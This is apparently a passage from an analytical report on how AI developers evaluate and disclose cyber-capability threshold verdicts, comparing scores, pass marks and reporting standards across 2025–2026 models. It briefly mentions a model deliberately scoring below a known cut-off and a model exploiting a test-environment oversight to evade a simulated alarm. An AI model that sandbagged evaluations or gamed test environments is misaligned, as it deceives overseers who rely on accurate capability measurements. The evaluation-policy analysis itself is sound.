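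Developers can also reply that no CTF score would show that a model is dangerous, because real operations are longer and, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, more ambiguous. On this view, low scores are good evidence of safety, but high scores mean only that the developer needs a harder test. The reply is sound, but a developer that treats high scores as inconclusive can't also use them to rule out danger, so it must say what other evidence does. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3 Pro by citing its end-to-end challenges.

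Companies might also manipulate their results to stay under a published cut-off, a reasonable worry that the Forum's report does not raise. Suppose the cut-off is 80% on a set of 40 challenges, and a model has an 85% chance of solving each one. A single run has about a 14% chance of scoring below 80%. If the developer ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below the cut-off about 52% of the time.

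Secrecy doesn't prevent this, because the developer knows its own cut-off. Publishing the number of runs and every score would protect against it better. Secrecy does help against another kind of manipulation, in which a model learns the cut-off from its training data and deliberately scores below it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models that conceal their abilities are a challenge for future work.

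Some details are also sensitive. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review all of the group's material on AI and cyber threats for security risks before publication. Google DeepMind's estimates of how much of each stage of an attack AI could automate might show criminals where to use it. But publishing the pass mark for a private test, such as solving 10 of 13 challenges, would give an attacker almost no help.

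Perhaps the strongest reply is that experts can consider things a formula would miss. They can discount a flag that the model copied from the web, or decide that a shortcut deserves credit, as Google DeepMind's experts did for Gemini 3 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of overall judgement and suggests that experts ask whether the model does significantly better than existing resources at planning attacks, finding zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking hardened targets by itself.

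The Forum's list would make a useful structure for a verdict, but none of the three companies published a verdict that went through it item by item. The Forum also advises developers to consider mapping each threat that concerns them to particular tests. Developers can explain a verdict that rests on judgement, as courts do when they weigh evidence without a formula and still give their reasons, including the facts that would have led to a different decision.

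### Reporting standards

Chemical and biological testing already has a standard for this kind of explanation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for model reports. Under STREAM, a developer should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, and say what would falsify its conclusion. It should also disclose notable disagreements about the results and how long it had to interpret them before release. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests.

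Under STREAM, a developer can also leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the checklist. Usually two of them graded each benchmark independently, then all three resolved disagreements and invited the companies to object. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully or partly. The reporting on any single benchmark usually covered much less, so the companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices. But no report gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions, full details of elicitation, or an example question. These findings support Stein-Perlman's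 main complaint, at least for chemistry and biology, and rest on a more systematic method than his.

No cyber version of STREAM appears to exist, although McCaslin and colleagues thought extending the standard would be relatively straightforward. The newer alternatives are general. NIST drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests and invited comments until March 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a framework for reporting the whole process, from planning a test to publishing it, based partly on a review of 52 earlier publications. Developers could use either for cyber tests, but a cyber standard would also need to cover details such as whether the range had defenders and whether the model could search the web.

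### Late reports

A verdict is less useful if it comes after the release, even if it is well explained. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched in late March. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. A spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

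The delay mattered especially for cyber because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold. If the version released in March had already reached it, people were using the model for weeks before outsiders could learn of the warning. OpenAI also published its report on deep research, which contained the company's first Medium rating for cyber, weeks after the system's first release.

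### The verdicts side by side

No report in the table includes a pass mark for its cyber verdict, and only OpenAI's last three include a written aggregation rule. SAG is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. For Anthropic, the fifth column lists the people who set the model's overall safety level, because the company had no separate cyber threshold.

| Model and verdict | Tests and scores | Stated pass mark | Aggregation rule | Who decided | What would have changed the verdict |
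|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Low | Professional CTFs 1% | None | Absent | SAG, with the final say left to leadership | More help with real-world exploitation, amount not stated |
| o1: Low | Professional CTFs 13% | Indicator not published | Absent | SAG | As for GPT-4o |
| Deep research: Medium | Professional CTFs 47% offline, 70% with browsing | Indicators not published | Implied: CTF scores against indicators, then review | SAG | A score at the High indicator might have, after review |
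| o3: not High | Professional CTFs 59%; range 0 of 2 unaided | None ("sufficiently succeed") | Implied, but unclear whether one success was enough | SAG | Success on the CTFs, the range or both |
| GPT-5: not High | Professional CTFs 27%; range 0 of 5 unaided | None | Absent | SAG and leadership, under the framework | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: not High | Professional CTFs 76%; CVE-Bench about 80%; range 6 of 8, and 1 in part | Not published | Stated: must excel on all three, which is not sufficient | SAG and leadership | Better CTF and CVE-Bench scores, then a judgement |
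| GPT-5.2: not High | CTFs in chart only; CVE-Bench about 69%; range 6 of 9 | Not published | Stated, as above | SAG and leadership, under the framework | As above |
| GPT-5.2-Codex: not High | CTFs in chart only; CVE-Bench 87%; range 8 of 11 | Not published | Stated, as above | SAG and leadership | More consistency, then a judgement |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: no cyber verdict | CTFs 13 of 23 easy, 4 of 13 medium; all data taken in 2 of 3 ranges | None for danger | Stated only for running harder tests | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | No verdict to change |
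| Claude Opus 4: not catastrophically risky | CTFs 23 of 29 easy, 5 of 15 medium, 3 of 14 hard; no range scores | None | Implied: most weight on network CTFs and ranges | As above | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: no substantial increase in catastrophes | Cybench just over 80% within 30 attempts; success on 4 ranges, none on 5 | None | Implied: failed ranges and expert testing | As above | Probably success on the failed ranges |
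| Claude Opus 4.5: not catastrophically risky | Cybench 82% at pass@1; no range results | None | Absent | As above | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: alert reached, CCL not reached | Key skills 27 of 48, including 6 of 12 hard | Alert threshold not published; none for CCL | Implied: most weight on hard challenges | Google DeepMind, internally | More hard challenges solved, number not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: alert reached, CCL not reached | Key skills 27 of 48, including 4 of 12 hard | As above | Absent | Google DeepMind, internally | Not stated |
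| Gemini 3 Pro: alert reached, CCL not reached | Hard key skills 11 of 12; end-to-end 0 of 13 | As above | Implied: end-to-end challenges outweigh key skills | Security experts, then internal launch approval | End-to-end challenges solved, number not stated |

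## 2026: the first models treated as having crossed a cyber threshold

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it was also the first to pass all three tests OpenAI had required since November. The table compares it with GPT-5.2-Codex, which had not reached High seven weeks earlier.

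| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Chart only | Same level |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Range, 11 earlier scenarios | 8 passed | 10 passed |
| Range, 4 new scenarios | 0 passed | 2 passed |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's advantage was clearest on the cyber range, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. The real gap may be wider, because one of GPT-5.2-Codex's passes came from an unintended route that OpenAI had since closed, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired scenario.

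OpenAI had also become stricter about shortcuts. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited an oversight in the test environment to get around a simulated alarm system. OpenAI fixed the oversight, and when the model could no longer succeed, recorded a failure. In December, OpenAI had counted such a solution as a full pass.

The models performed about the same on the other two tests. Their CTF results matched, and OpenAI called their CVE-Bench results comparable. If the 102 CVE-Bench runs were independent, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the difference between 87% and 90% could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked the consistency that CVE-Bench measures.

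### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had met all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", a new name for the pass marks.

OpenAI kept its 2025 rule that passing all three tests does not by itself make a model High, but in effect it added the default it already used in biology. A model that passes all three now gets High safeguards unless OpenAI has good reason to think the model is below the threshold.

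Under this default, a model that has passed every test is treated as High even if doubt remains about whether it has the abilities in the High threshold. Until February, such doubt kept a model below High.

The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much this matters, because OpenAI could have used it to defend another "not High". The model solved nothing on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. It failed the range scenario in which it had to evade active defences. On Irregular's other challenges it did no better overall than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which scored 100%, 80% and 53% in the three categories and which OpenAI had said had no plausible chance of reaching High. (Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison is loose.)

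However, the burden of proof shifts only when a model has passed all three tests. If a model misses one by a few points, OpenAI can still call it "not High" without showing that the miss was due to a lack of ability rather than chance or weak elicitation. The pass marks therefore matter more than before, but OpenAI still did not publish them.

The precaution also disrupted OpenAI's release fairly little. Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber abilities by default, under monitoring, and people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. When the evidence is uncertain, a developer will find it harder to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if the safeguards would delay its release by months.

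### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro the same month and kept its verdict at "CCL not reached". According to the model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the company ran additional cyber tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. It found that the new model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and also reached the alert threshold, but not "the levels of uplift required for the CCL".

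That explanation restates the verdict without giving grounds for it. Google DeepMind published no cyber scores for the model and referred readers to the November report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of its evaluations. The main support for the November verdict had been the score of 0 out of 13 on end-to-end challenges. That support would be weaker if the improved model completed one or two of them, and outsiders could not check whether it had.

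The only specific finding was about Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons at greater length. When Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of running the model, it did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with large amounts of computing, the model showed no greater ability in this mode. This matters for uplift because an attacker pays for every attempt, so a mode that costs more and solves no more does not make an attack cheaper.

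Google DeepMind followed the same two-step procedure as in 2025 and still published no rule for the second step. Because its models had already reached the alert threshold, the company had to base each cyber verdict on that model's own tests, so the missing scores matter more than they would have a year earlier.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February under ASL-3. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company then applied it, still had no cyber threshold. Anthropic's Cyber team contributed to the internal capability report, but the company's published determination covered only the next thresholds for automating AI research and for CBRN weapons, with no visible rule for cyber.

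Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench, so the benchmark was no longer informative. Anthropic also tested the model on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real flaws in open-source software, but reported the result under general capabilities rather than dangerous ones. The report's section on dangerous capabilities included an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly US AISI).

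OpenAI treated passed cyber tests as a reason to apply its higher level, but Anthropic responded differently to a similar problem with its AI research threshold. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic then relied on expert judgement, in the form of qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. It concluded that the model was below the threshold and kept the lower level. As a precaution, it also prepared a report on sabotage risks to the standard it would need above the threshold.

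The most informative public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, came from cyber ranges and work on real software. The newer checkpoint that completed AISI's Cooling Tower range also finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the earlier checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW, a security firm, had ten experts test how well the model finds vulnerabilities. It missed 42% fewer than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

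OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. AISI did not draw a threshold verdict from either model's results. It wrote that the evidence did not show when AI would reach specific capability thresholds or how the models would perform against defended company networks.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

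In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity. The question for OpenAI's strongest models was now whether they had reached Critical, the level at which a model can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol for security professionals, came closest to the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged it High but not Critical in August. OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Together, the flaws could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. They had also found serious flaws in a mobile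 operating system, a database and an operating system kernel.

These findings look like partial evidence for Critical. OpenAI may have discounted them because its researchers were directing the work, or because finding a flaw is easier than building a working exploit. The statement that Help Net Security quotes gives neither reason.

OpenAI had announced a different conclusion about its next model a few days earlier. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had used the same wording for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and it again acted before it had proof, pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This time, however, it went on to confirm the finding, and *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

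#### The evidence

The main numerical results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, come from automated tests, attacks on real software under expert supervision, and tests by Irregular.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known V8 flaws into exploits | Chart only | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, pass@4 | Work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
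| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete multi-stage attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks, because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, and because OpenAI suspected contamination. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different, already public flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

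The attacks on real software are stronger evidence. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). Experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so OpenAI asked the model to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

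#### From the evidence to the verdict

OpenAI did not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met. Its summary of the verdict resembles the first condition but is worded more loosely. In the framework, that condition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in hardened critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI wrote in the summary that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

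The difference matters because the evidence fits the summary better than the framework. OpenAI's own two targets, one browser and one operating system, are not "many" systems. Irregular's results add other browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest FrontierCyber category. OpenAI described both of its targets as hardened, so the two companies probably use the word differently. Under Irregular's stricter usage, the case that Astra met the written threshold would be much weaker.

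OpenAI gave no threshold for any of the cyber tests and no rule for combining their results. The three-test rule from 2025 applied only to High, and OpenAI had since retired two of the three tests, the CTFs and CVE-Bench. For biology, the same model report gives a numerical threshold for each test. Astra stayed below all four current thresholds for Critical, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. Readers can check that reasoning or dispute the numbers, which they cannot do for the cyber verdict.

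The missing rule weakens a negative verdict more than a positive one. A model that has built a working exploit for the official release of a major browser has shown that it can do so, whatever it scored elsewhere. But to conclude that GPT-5.6-Cyber was below Critical, OpenAI needed some idea of how many such successes would make a model Critical, and it has not published any such standard.

The latest model to receive a Critical verdict is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, which OpenAI announced in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber had scored 32.1%. A model can therefore be rated Critical while failing more than half of a benchmark's challenges. The verdict is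 unsurprising, since OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks.

### How much warning the earlier verdicts gave

The crossings followed the last "not reached" verdicts closely.

| Earlier verdict | Later verdict | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max not High, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex not High, 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 49 |
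| GPT-5.6 Sol High, below Critical, 9 July 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra, 7 August 2026 | 29 |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra, 7 August 2026 | Astra meets Critical, 1 September 2026 | 25 |

OpenAI's test results gave warning that a model would reach its High cyber threshold. Rising scores led the company to announce on 10 December 2025 that it was planning for that level, about eight weeks before it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached it. The next day, however, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High, which would have misled anyone who took it as a forecast for later models. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the strengths of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

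The public had less warning of Critical. Once a model had passed the tests for High, better scores on them could not show how close it was to Critical. On the tests that did separate Astra from its predecessor, results jumped rather than improving gradually, most clearly on Sandbox Bench, where the number of solved challenges rose from one to ten. A safety margin like the one Google DeepMind uses would have had to be very wide to catch a change that large between two consecutive flagship models.

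OpenAI did not revise its earlier verdicts after either crossing. In February it repeated that previous models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on one or more tests. Keeping those verdicts was consistent with its rule, but harder to defend by the standard it had just adopted. If a score of 90% on CVE-Bench meant that OpenAI could not rule out High, then 87%, which was within the margin of error, was a weak basis for ruling it out. The range results give a better reason for treating the two models differently, but OpenAI's December verdict did not rely on them.

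The crossings suggest that "not High" was a much less stable conclusion in December than it had been for GPT-4o or o1. They don't show that the earlier verdicts were wrong, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a stronger model and OpenAI did not know whether even that model was really High. There is no comparable check on Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's earlier verdicts, because neither company announced a crossing for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Opus 4.6.

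### Tests that last only months

By 2026, developers and government testers were running out of tests that were hard enough for the best models. AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

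AISI could no longer measure the full extent of the two models' abilities. Help Net Security reports that both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited test suite, even with a cap on how much text they could process per task. Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks long enough that it starts to fail. AISI said that without the cap, success rates would have been too high for a reliable estimate. It began building harder tests with active defences.

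OpenAI's replacement tests were becoming too easy at a similar rate. It retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench less than ten months after publishing the rule that depended on them. It replaced them with four public benchmarks, and Astra scored 100% on one and 99.2% on another in the same report that announced the change. Outside tests did not stay difficult for much longer. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench in February, and seven months later Astra solved nine of its ten challenges.

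When a developer's tests are saturated and it has no harder ones, it must either apply the safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, or rely on expert judgement. To show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer can test it on real software, as OpenAI did with Astra, because there is always a better-protected target to try.

But results on real software are difficult to compare or repeat. Once the software's maker fixes the flaws one model found, the next model faces a harder target. OpenAI also withheld the names of the products Astra attacked and the details of its exploits, to protect systems that might not yet be patched. The reason is sound, but outsiders can check less about the expert-led tests of Astra than they could about the old CTF scores.
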